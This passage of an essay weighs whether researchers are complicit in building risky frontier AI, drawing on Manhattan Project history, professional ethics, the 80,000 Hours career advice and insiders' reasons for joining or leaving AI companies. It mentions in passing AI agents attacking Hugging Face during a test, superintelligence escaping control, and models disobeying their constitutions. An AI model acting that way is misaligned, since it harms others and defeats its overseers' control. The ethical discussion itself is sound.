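Worrying about complicity may also lead people to care more about their own innocence than about what happens to others. If the safety researcher resigns for this reason and the models become more dangerous, her resignation has not helped the people at risk.

Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can be the lesser evil. Aid workers in a war zone may have to supply a warlord in order to feed people who would otherwise starve. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* quotes their view that it is better to admit contributing to wrongdoing than to deny it because one's intentions are pure. Aid workers who admit it have a reason to give the warlord as little as possible, and to stop when the food no longer reaches the hungry. Complicity is therefore a reason against doing something, but other reasons can outweigh it.

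Gardner limits who can use this defence. He considers an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, someone else would. The dealer must justify his own sales. He could cite the sales he takes from competitors only if he dealt in arms to prevent them, which he plainly does not. By this test, George could defend taking the chemical weapons job if he took it to keep out his keener rival, but Ruth could not defend taking hers in the same way if she really took it for the salary.

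This is a sensible test of whether someone deserves credit for a good result, but a less convincing test of what they should do. If Ruth's work would make everyone safer, the people at risk would want her to take the job even if she cared only about the money. Her motive matters more to them as evidence of what she will do if the company later offers her a bonus for work that makes them less safe.

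### If the project is not wrong

All these accounts apply only if the group is doing something wrong. If building superintelligence is permissible, the engineers who help are not complicit in anything, so calling them complicit without first arguing that the project is wrong assumes the conclusion. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the project is wrong might give complicity about half as much weight as someone who is certain that it is.

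But a permissible project can include wrongful acts. Suppose a manager hides a failed safety test from regulators, and an engineer knowingly rewrites the report to help him. She is complicit in the deception, even if the company is right to build the model.

Lawson thinks his account applies to praiseworthy acts as much as to blameworthy ones, so people can also share the credit for what a group does well. If a company's model helped to cure a cancer, the data labeller who corrected its mathematics could take a little of the credit, even if another mathematician would have done the same work. But an employee who claims credit on these grounds can't also dismiss her part in the danger by saying that someone else would have taken her place.

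## Whether researchers have special duties

An electrician who wires a data centre and a researcher who designs a training run both contribute to advanced AI, but many people think the researcher owes the public more. They might base this on what researchers can change, what they know, what they have already done, what they gain, or the profession they belong to. These reasons support different duties, and none applies to every researcher.

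| Ground | What it would mainly require | Researchers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to affect the outcome | Refraining from a dangerous step, or delaying it | Those whose choices change nothing |
| Expert knowledge | Foreseeing dangers and warning others | Those whose employer keeps them in the dark |
| Having helped to create the danger | Repairing what they can, and not adding to it | Newcomers |
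| Benefit received | Sharing the gains, or paying towards repair | Those who gained little |
| Professional role | Meeting the standards of the profession | Those who belong to no profession |

Physicists faced much the same question over the atomic bomb, and several of them wrote down what they thought they owed.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began looking for a way to start a nuclear chain reaction. By 1935 he was urging British colleagues to show dangerous results only to one another, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. They thought his idea unworkable and secrecy alien to science. Szilard predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late.

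In January 1939, Leo Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard, as he recalled in reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

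On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. In March the French group published its finding that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, but Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to hold back the Columbia papers.

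Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to back the plan.

In his correspondence with Szilard, Joliot accepted the principle but refused, arguing that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. Weart reports that the French had other reasons too. They thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs, and that they might struggle to raise money for the stations if someone else published first. They had also read a news story that wrongly suggested Americans had already announced the discovery.

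In April the French published an estimate that each split releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Joliot's argument was weaker than he realised, because only his group and Columbia were then doing this kind of experiment. If both had kept quiet, the secret might have lasted a while. But Fermi had told Joliot that, as far as Fermi knew, every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, so Joliot may have made the wrong decision without deserving much blame.

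Secrecy worked better in 1940, when scientists arranged it without the American government. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi wanted to publish, but a senior colleague persuaded him not to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that, without his realising it, pointed to the easiest route to a bomb. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them.

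These people could affect the outcome, so they had a strong reason to keep quiet. But their duty was a general one by the earlier test, because anyone else in the same position would have had it too. A cleaner who found the carbon measurement in a wastepaper basket would also have had a duty not to send it to Berlin. The most powerful people were not always researchers, either. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

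Szilard also saw that secrecy would harm young physicists more than famous ones. He suggested extra pay for those who gave up publishing before they had made their names. That seems fair, since a few people would be making a sacrifice for everyone's safety.

Szilard's case most resembles that of an AI researcher who finds a cheap way to make models more dangerous, because every rival could use the method once it was public. But Szilard wanted to keep results from a hostile government. A researcher who fears what her own employer might build does not prevent it by keeping her results inside the company. AI companies hide many of their methods for commercial reasons, so secrecy by itself is poor evidence that they are being careful.

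### What expert knowledge requires

In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists, led by James Franck, sent the Secretary of War what became known as the *Franck Report*. They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of humanity knew nothing about. They wrote that knowing of the danger gave them a duty to offer advice.

The Franck Report of June 1945 proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. It also recommended international control of uranium and warned that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

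The word "citizens" fits the argument, because anyone who knew what they knew would have had the same duty to warn. Training can also give experts a duty to investigate, since a physicist who suspects a flaw in a reactor, unlike a passer-by, can check the calculation.

But scientists who knew the physics disagreed about what to recommend. In the same month, a panel of four senior project scientists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, gave the government different advice. In Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), they recognise an obligation to their nation to use the bombs to help save American lives. They wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the work first. The two groups differed over politics and whose lives should count most, questions on which physicists have no special authority. Franck's committee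 acknowledged this about national and international policy. Experts therefore owe the public an accurate account of the danger, but the public need not defer to them about what to do.

In 1945 only insiders could warn anyone about the atomic bomb, because the project was secret. Today newspapers discuss the possibility that AI will kill everyone, so a researcher who merely repeats it adds little. Her duty is stronger when she knows something outsiders don't, such as the result of an unpublished safety test or the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. She also has to convey more uncertainty than Franck's committee did. The physicists had good reason to expect that the bomb would work, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would escape control.

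### Having helped to create the danger

Having helped to create a danger can give someone a special duty in the strict sense, whereas knowledge and ability cannot. If a lorry sheds its load on a motorway, every driver who sees it should warn others, but the lorry's driver should also stay and help clear the road, even if the straps broke through no fault of his own. Another driver who knew as much and was as able to help would not owe as much.

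Szilard had reason to feel such a duty. After he failed to keep fission secret, he and Albert Einstein helped bring about the American government's first committee on uranium. On 17 July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned the president not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless detailed surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. Szilard (1945) wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that America's lead in atomic power brought with it an "obligation of restraint".

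He had made a more personal argument two weeks earlier in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. Many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting their country's crimes, he wrote, but the scientists would have less excuse for silence because they could speak without risking their lives or liberty. He admitted that the petition had little chance of changing anything.

The signers included junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Someone later drew up lists that classed them as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

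The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat told of first trying to put the idea of an atomic bomb out of his mind, in words quoted by The Independent, but he feared that someone else would build one. He joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

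Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. Many others had also joined mainly because of Germany. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the reason they most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, while others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

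Leaving ended Rotblat's contribution but did nothing to reduce the danger, especially as the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he keep his reasons to himself. He made amends afterwards by moving into medical physics, helping to organise a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, and working with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to avoid nuclear war. Every physicist on the project had a duty to reconsider their reasons for building the bomb once the main one had disappeared, though few people would say that they all owed the world forty years of work like Rotblat's.

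An AI researcher who joined a company to keep it ahead of a careless rival has a similar duty to check whether the rival is still close. She is unlikely to get as clear an answer as Rotblat did, because her company's competitors release new models every few months.

A more important difference is that an AI system can do harm before anyone decides to use it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. The bomb could harm nobody in Japan until the president decided to use it, so the physicists could still hope to influence that decision after they had built it. AI researchers therefore have less reason than the physicists did to finish the work first and argue about its use later.

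This ground for special duties does not yet apply to Ruth, because she has not worked on frontier models. It applies strongly to someone like Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies those models.

### Benefiting from the work

Some researchers have grown rich from AI, and many others trained at public expense. They plausibly owe something in return, but it is hard to say what. If taxpayers spent $200,000 on a researcher's doctorate, she can repay them through her taxes or her teaching. They have no obvious right to demand that she build AI or refuse to.

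A benefit matters more when it comes from endangering other people. If Ruth earned an extra $400,000 a year by helping to put others at risk, she would have good reason to spend part of it on making them safer. Doing so would not make it permissible to endanger them, just as donating to a hospital does not make it permissible to drive recklessly. An investor who made the same amount from the company's shares would owe much the same, while a badly paid doctoral student who made an important discovery would owe almost nothing for this reason.

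Researchers' financial interests also affect whether people believe their warnings and their assurances of safety. Szilard patented his chain reaction in the 1930s to control how others used it, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, but British physicists suspected him of trying to make a profit. Outsiders have reason to doubt AI researchers who own shares in their company when they say its models are safe. These researchers should disclose what they own and let someone without shares check their judgment.

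### Whether a scientist's role removes duties

A profession can add to people's duties or remove some of them. Scientists must report their data honestly, respond to valid criticism and review one another's papers. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crime need not report it, although most other people should.

The physicist Percy Bridgman claimed a similar exemption for scientists. He believed that they must be completely free to investigate nature, and that making them responsible for the effects of their discoveries would threaten that freedom. When Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin", Bridgman replied, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." Harrison, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that people cannot pick and choose among the truths science uncovers. On this view, scientists should make discoveries and let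 society decide how to use them.

This division of labour has some merit. Scientists are often poor at predicting how people will use a discovery, and voters never elected them to decide which discoveries the world should have. If every laboratory suppressed whatever its director thought harmful, medicine would suffer. Still, Szilard wanted to choose only when to print facts about uranium, not which ones were true. Bridgman himself admitted, in *Some of the broader implications of science*, that nothing guarantees society will use inventions well.

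The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* that scientists share everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent. Suppose a farmer burns the brush off a field in a dry summer, and the fire spreads to his neighbour's barn. He was reckless if he knew the fire might spread and didn't care, and negligent if he never thought about it when he should have. He is responsible for the damage in both cases.

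Scientists would be exempt from this duty only if knowledge mattered more than anything else, or if somebody else took it over. Douglas points out that nobody thinks knowledge matters that much. If people did, parents would hand over their children for chemical testing. The lawyer's exemption works because other people have the job of uncovering crimes, but science has no equivalent. Overseers could take over the duty only if they followed the research at every stage and had the power to change it, and scientists would then lose the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect.

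Her best example comes from the atomic bomb project, where some scientists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe investigated and concluded that this was impossible. Only people immersed in the work could have thought of the danger and ruled it out.

In *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, Jalloh (2024) defends a more modest version of Bridgman's view, on which moral and political values should not decide which theories scientists accept, but scientists may still act on those values as citizens. Bridgman did so himself. His measurements of how uranium and plutonium behave under high pressure helped the designers of the kind of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the danger that a planned test at sea might make the ocean explode, although he said he was more worried about a public backlash against science.

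This version is plausible when the question is whether a theory is true. But researchers still have to ask whether they should run an experiment, because that is a decision to act. Even judging evidence can involve values, as Douglas says. Imagine a company that tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. A strict test lets through two dangerous models but blocks 180 safe ones. A lenient test lets through ten dangerous models and blocks only 45 safe ones. The tester can't choose between them using statistics alone, because the choice depends on how bad it is to release a dangerous model.

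By Douglas's standard, an AI company's safety team and outside evaluators do not relieve its other researchers of the duty, though the company might argue that they do. An outside evaluator such as METR can publish its findings, but it can't stop a training run, and the company chooses much of what it sees. Many AI researchers are therefore in a worse position than either Bridgman or Douglas had in mind, because they have given up much of their freedom to an employer and still have the duty.

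Bethe could rule the disaster out because physicists understood the atmosphere well enough, but no one can yet do a similar calculation showing that a superintelligence would remain under control. If a careful researcher can't rule out a catastrophe, then on Douglas's account she must ask whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and she is reckless if she goes ahead when they don't.

Negligence is harder to judge, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this is fairly easy to establish for scientists, since they constantly discuss one another's work. But a whole field can be careless, and most of the AI experts in the 2025 survey had never heard of instrumental convergence. Common practice is not always a good enough standard. In 1932 an American court found the owners of two tugs negligent for not providing working radios, although most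 tug owners didn't provide them either.

Douglas thinks scientists have the same duty of care as drivers, and that this duty does not come from their power. Scientists have to take more trouble over it because they can do far more damage.

### What professions now ask

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, last revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, computing professionals should contribute to human well-being, avoid harm and assess the risks of their systems, taking extraordinary care with machine learning. They must also report signs of danger, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but AI work doesn't require membership, so an expelled member can keep working, unlike a doctor who loses her licence.

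Expectations of scientists in general have risen too. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) reports that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities include benefiting humanity as well as treating experimental subjects ethically. The duty to benefit humanity would not help Ruth choose, because people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to stop it both say they are trying to do that. *The moral terrain of science* (Douglas, 2014) separates minimum demands from ideals, and duties of individuals from duties of the scientific community. Each researcher must at minimum not hide a failed safety test, but the community has to organise a system like Breit's committee, because a junior researcher can't do it alone.

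Mathematicians have less of a tradition of this kind. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) sets out a voluntary course Chiodo has taught at Cambridge since 2016. The course began with a nine-minute talk after a lecture on the day of a careers fair, when he asked students to think about who they would be giving powerful tools to. The *Primer* now cites Jacob Coxon, a Cambridge mathematics graduate, as an example of an AI developer who resigned over the danger. Chiodo advises students to raise objections with their employer and colleagues, and to save money early so that they can afford to leave. He thinks mathematicians need an equivalent of the Hippocratic oath, but that an oath alone is not enough.

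Chiodo also teaches them to answer an employer who says "If you don't do it, someone else will" by changing "will" to "might", because few people have a mathematician's training and a new team may struggle to take over technical work if nobody from the old one explains it. He adds that the employer's sentence is logically equivalent to "If no one else does it, you will", which he finds absurd. The equivalence shows only that the employer has assumed someone will do the work. That assumption is often true at a frontier company with many applicants and with AI writing most of the code.

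Chiodo also uses Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment to warn students that people in authority can lead others to act against their own morals. Milgram told 40 male volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. Psychology students predicted that about 1% would go all the way to 450 volts, but 26 of the 40 did, many of them under visible stress. Milgram concluded that people who see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes stop feeling responsible for what they do. An AI engineer has months to reflect rather than an hour, but unlike Milgram's volunteers, she can lose her salary by refusing.

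It is less clear how AI researchers see their own responsibility. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and compared the interviews with millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identify four main difficulties people have in making sense of AI: deciding who is responsible for its effects on society, keeping up with the news, talking to people outside their own group, and weighing competing goals. They designed the study to develop a theory, not to measure how common each view is, so it doesn't show whether most AI researchers would side with Rotblat or with the colleagues who left such questions to others.

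## Joining an AI company in order to make it safer

Ruth might plan to do safety work, or to push for caution in whatever job she gets. She would then have a better defence than saying that someone else would do the same work, because she expects to do something the next candidate wouldn't.

1. The company will go on trying to build superintelligence whether or not Ruth joins.
2. She would lower the risk by more than her work there raised it.
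3. She could not lower it as much from anywhere else.
4. So she may join, and if the cost to her is moderate, she must.

If whether an act is permissible depends only on its results, the first two premises are enough to show that she may join. Showing that she must join also requires the third premise and a duty to rescue. Someone who thinks it is wrong to take part in an unjust project, even for a good end, can accept all three premises and still tell her to refuse.

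### Ben and Lawrence's debate

In August 2024, Ben and Lawrence debated this question on LessWrong. They were assigned sides at random and spent under two hours looking for the strongest case, so neither necessarily believed what they wrote. Both assumed that the companies risk human extinction or a permanent takeover by AI.

| Ben's reason to join | Ben's limits on it | Lawrence's reply |
|---|---|---|
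| A concrete way to avert the danger | A 10% chance of success is enough, but a vague hope is not | Few people who join have such a plan, and most come largely for money or status |
| Limiting the damage from within | Most people are too weak to resist the pressure inside | Hardly anyone has managed it at an AI company |
| Informing outsiders from a senior post | The person must say loudly that the technology could kill everyone | Nobody does this, because a company that said so could not grow large |
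| Keeping some power in opposing hands | Only a handful should try, and perhaps nobody where extinction is at stake | Most people who think they are in this position are wrong |

Lawrence's third reply is now somewhat out of date. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger publicly backed part of Coxon's warning while still leading alignment science at Anthropic. But Ben was describing someone bolder, a leader who regularly begs the public to shut the company down.

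Lawrence argued that pay and status already draw too many people to the companies, so one more person joining does harm on average. Working there also changes how people think. They can come to see a pause in AI development as unthinkable, and they can always find a reason to postpone an objection. Lawrence made an exception for researchers who need a company's unreleased models or computing power, are free to choose their own research, and care little about money or approval. If one candidate in five met each condition, and the conditions were independent, fewer than one in a hundred would meet all three. Lawrence thinks companies tend to hire agreeable people, so the true share may be even lower.

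The two also disagreed about what such people could do instead. Ben guessed that the companies employed about 200 safety and policy researchers, that independent organisations couldn't absorb them, and that many would end up at trading firms. Lawrence answered that evaluators such as METR struggle to hire because they pay less. Ruth already has a university post where she can do safety research, so the third premise is harder to defend in her case than for someone whose alternative is finance.

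By the end, Lawrence and Ben agreed that joining can be right but rarely is in practice. Lawrence estimated that of the thousands of people who had joined citing safety, fewer than ten had met any of Ben's conditions. Neither offered data. But if that guess is roughly right, someone who knows only that they mean well should put their own chance of being an exception below 1%, and should want a written plan before raising that estimate.

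### What 80,000 Hours advises

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has probably influenced more of these decisions than any philosopher. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) answers "it's complicated", but recommends some jobs that directly target the largest dangers, such as safety research, protecting models from theft, and writing rules for their safe release. Someone in one of these jobs can lower the risk even if the company as a whole raises it. A security engineer at a reckless company may do good, because a stolen model could be even more dangerous, while the company's press officer probably does harm.

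80,000 Hours advises against most other jobs, from making models more powerful to sales and fundraising, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. The charity was less strict in 2023, when it thought many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It also asked whether such a job could be wrong even if it did good on balance, and said it was hugely uncertain.

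In July 2026 the charity 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI was advancing so fast. More of its readers will therefore see jobs at AI companies, and some may apply without reading the warnings. The charity also discloses a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

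Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. He told the interviewer Wiblin that humanity is handling advanced AI about as badly as possible, and that if it stays reckless, the odds of things going well are roughly even. He thinks Anthropic is managing to compete while still putting safety first. He also rejects the common view that every company would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right about that, an insider who argues for caution at some companies will face colleagues who do not want to slow down.

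The eleven anonymous experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted in 2022 differ more sharply. One tells readers to make sure their work isn't helping to destroy humanity, "or don't work". Another thinks a junior researcher could take a capabilities job to learn the skills, but only if she kept friends who worry about AI. This expert would not be surprised if someone who joined a company came to think the danger overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before they joined.

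A third expert approves of capabilities work at a large company for people who can build trust between rivals, since rivals who trust one another could agree on safety rules. In this expert's view, a 1% reduction, achieved honestly, in one company's estimate that another will betray it would be enough to justify the work, but a 0.1% reduction might not be. The same expert advises anyone with an idea that would bring advanced AI forward by six months to consider hiding it from their employer. That advice is hard to reconcile with the goal of building trust, because a researcher who hides her best idea isn't dealing with her own company in good faith.

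### When safety work speeds AI up

All this assumes that safety work makes AI safer. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that at the frontier companies it does more harm than good. In his view, methods for inspecting and steering models also help companies turn them into products. Managers can make safety researchers choose between moving to product work and losing their jobs. A visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealists and reassure customers and politicians. Ellen doubts that safety methods can ever catch up with systems that other engineers keep making more complicated, so he sees little benefit to offset these harms.

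The standard example of safety work that may also speed up AI development is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training then steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers value the method because it makes models easier to control. It also made chatbots much more useful, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the whole field.

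If, as before, the risk is 5% and research removes a tenth of it each year, a safety method that brings superintelligence forward by six months adds about 0.25 percentage points of risk. It would need to remove a twentieth of the total risk to break even. A method that brings superintelligence forward by a week would need to remove only about a five-hundredth. That is still a lot for one person's work, but most safety projects presumably speed AI up by far less than a week.

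Ellen's argument is strongest against work that makes a model more obedient or pleasant, because customers pay for that. It is weaker against tests for deception, or against security that stops thieves from copying a model. And if safety and capabilities are as hard to separate as he suggests, staying away would leave most of the work that safety depends on to people who don't care about safety, as a commenter on the debate between Ben and Lawrence observed.

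Coxon makes a more moderate complaint: he thinks the companies' safety work is real but inadequate given the pressure it operates under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. If he is right, an extra safety researcher may achieve less than someone who reduces that pressure, for example by helping to draft a law that binds every company.

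### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his reasons in unusual detail when he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he works on the constitution for Claude, a document describing the character the company wants its model to have.

Carlsmith sees a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity's future, and he thinks Anthropic could play an important part in causing this. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that the medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk. He would support a well-designed global ban on building superintelligence until researchers understand much better how to do it safely. The only good reason he sees for anyone to try now is that someone else will if they don't.

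He still believes that Anthropic does more good than harm. A leading company can show its rivals how to test carefully, publish evidence of danger and strengthen the case for regulation. He would feel worse about the present situation without Anthropic, though he notes that the comparison depends on what its staff would be doing instead. But his decision doesn't depend on this judgment. People who join an organisation mostly strengthen whatever it already does, so joining a harmful one usually does harm, but a particular person's work can have the opposite effect.

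Carlsmith is less sure that his own work on an AI constitution will help, because a constitution helps only if the model follows it, and he suspects that most of the danger comes from AI systems that would disobey theirs. He still thought the work worth trying, partly because, after years of writing about frontier companies from outside, he would learn how one operates.

Carlsmith also considers an objection based on the prisoner's dilemma. If all the companies ought to stop, perhaps Anthropic should do what it wants the others to do, just as you should cooperate with your psychological twin. He replies that some competitors intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so they are not reasoning as Anthropic would, and its choice doesn't indicate what they will do. This is a fair answer for the company, but it works less well for an individual. Many researchers who share his worries face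 nearly the same choice and do reason alike, so a good argument for one of them to join is likely to persuade dozens. Carlsmith acknowledges part of this problem when he accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the talent in AI safety, and that he is adding to the concentration.

### A one in four chance of a terrible mistake

Another Anthropic employee defends working on capabilities, which is harder to justify. They believe that doing this work at Anthropic lowers existential risk, but see about a 25% chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake.

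That figure doesn't make the decision irrational. Suppose that the work lowers the risk by one unit if the employee is right and raises it by h units if not. On average it lowers the risk by

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × h

units, which is positive as long as h is less than three. If the harm and the benefit are about the same size, the work comes out well ahead.

But the 25% chance of harm is an estimate by someone who took the job, and it may well be too low because of the unilateralist's curse. If the true chance were 50%, and the possible harm and benefit were equally large, the work would have no net benefit on average. Even an expected net benefit would not be enough to justify the work if people may impose serious risks only under fair and accountable arrangements.

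Still, an employee who states such a number gives others something to check. It would help if the employee also said what evidence would raise it to 50%, and whether they would then leave.

### Red lines and outside friends

People on both sides of this dispute agree that insiders may deceive themselves. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote when he left that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

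Money is the most obvious danger. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's culture interview includes a question about putting the company's mission before its future share price, but a candidate loses nothing by giving the right answer. Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity. Coxon told Axios that he resigned two months before any of his shares vested. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, both for his family and freedom and for what he could donate, and to give them up if they seemed likely to distort his decisions. A colleague of his who also holds shares says he has never noticed them affecting his arguments for costly safety measures, but critics answered that people often fail to notice what sways them.

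Promising the shares to charity does not remove an employee's interest in the share price. Anthropic matches some early employees' gifts three to one, so someone who pledged $1 million in shares would expect charities to receive $4 million. A generous person would then have even more reason to want the share price to hold up.

Ben's remedy is to publish a list of red lines before joining and give three outside friends the power to "fire" you. They would check in every quarter, and you would resign if two of them told you to. Ben thinks a company's refusal to hire anyone on these terms would show that nobody could ethically work there. 80,000 Hours also recommends more ordinary precautions, such as keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, saving enough to live on for six to twelve months, and noticing when a manager changes your job into something you didn't sign up for.

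Requiring two votes out of three makes both kinds of mistake less likely if the friends judge independently. Suppose each friend has a 70% chance of recognising when Ruth ought to leave, and a 10% chance of telling her to leave when she shouldn't. At least two of them will then tell her to go 78% of the time when she ought to, and only 3% of the time when she ought not to. But their judgments wouldn't be independent, because all three would rely on what they heard from Ruth, whose judgment they were supposed to check. Her contract would probably also forbid her to tell them much about unreleased models.

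There is little evidence about whether such commitments hold. Lawrence thinks that few people make explicit ones and that few of those who do keep them. Both debaters wanted to test this, but neither reported results. Milgram's obedient volunteers give reason for doubt, though none had set a limit beforehand.

One Anthropic employee wrote down red lines, some before joining and some later, and published a sample. They include losing trust in the leaders' integrity, concluding that the company is bad for the world, and a severe or wilful violation of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. When Anthropic rewrote that policy, critics asked whether it had crossed that line, since many people had understood the old version as a lasting promise. The employee said it had not, arguing that changing a policy is different from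 breaking it and that the new version suited the circumstances better.

He may well be right about the new policy. But a red line based on the company's own rules changes whenever the company rewrites them, and he was the one who decided whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ruth could do better by promising to resign over an event that outsiders can see, such as the company releasing a model within a month of an outside evaluator publicly advising against it.

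### The same argument in a criminal gang

Suppose a gang of 1,000 people kills 1,000 people a year, and an accountant is thinking of joining to make it less violent. The gang will exist anyway, she is gentler than the accountant it would otherwise hire, and she can't influence it from outside. Most people would say she shouldn't join, even though every premise of the insider's argument could be true of her.

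One reason is that the argument persuades too many people. Ben thinks that if half of all Nazis had been opponents working from within, they would obviously have made the wrong choice, and he suggests that opponents should supply no more than about 5% of an organisation's resources. Suppose the gang has 1,000 members, including 500 opponents, and each member's ordinary work causes one death a year. The first ten opponents to join can each prevent five deaths a year by warning victims, but such opportunities run out, and the next 490 each prevent only a tenth of a death. The gang then kills 901 people a year. If the 490 had stayed away and the gang had replaced half of them, it would have killed 705. The 490 do good only if the gang would otherwise have replaced more than nine in ten of them.

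Something similar may be true at a frontier company. The first person to build a system for monitoring AI agents could prevent a lot of harm, while the five-hundredth safety-minded engineer might add little safety and still do as much ordinary work as anyone else. Ruth should therefore ask how many people like her the company already has.

The accountant would also have to lie about why she came and commit crimes to prove her loyalty. Police officers who infiltrate gangs lie as well, but they report to someone outside who can pull them out, and there are crimes they may not commit. A researcher who joins an AI company, by contrast, can be open about her aims because its leaders say they want safety. But she usually has no one outside the company who can pull her out, a role Ben's three friends would fill.

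Defenders of AI companies will reject this comparison because the companies' work is legal and many people think it does great good. They can fairly do so if they consider the danger small. The comparison is harder to reject for people who think, as Carlsmith does, that their employer might help destroy humanity, because legality would not help the victims. Like the police officer, they need limits on what they will do for the cause. Ruth might agree to test models for dangerous abilities but refuse to help train more powerful ones, and she should tell the company so before she signs.

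## Resigning, refusing together and speaking out

Suppose Ruth takes the job and a year later thinks the company is moving too fast to be safe. She could resign and go back to teaching without explaining why, resign and warn the public, or stay and try to change what the company does.

| Act | What it can achieve | What would make it a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving quietly | Ends her own part in the work and may slow the company slightly | The work is wrong, and nothing she could do inside would justify staying |
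| Leaving with a public warning | Gives outsiders and worried colleagues an informed person's view | She knows something that people need in order to protect themselves, and can tell them at moderate cost |
| Staying and pressing for change | Can alter particular decisions, using evidence that outsiders never see | She has real influence, or has promised to use her position in this way |

If employees leave without saying why, the company can't respond to their reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, says that when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He is praising his own strategy, but his account is plausible, and giving reasons should also work for people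 who leave. Ruth would risk little by telling her manager why she is leaving, so she probably ought to, even if she never speaks to a journalist.

### Coxon and Chughtai

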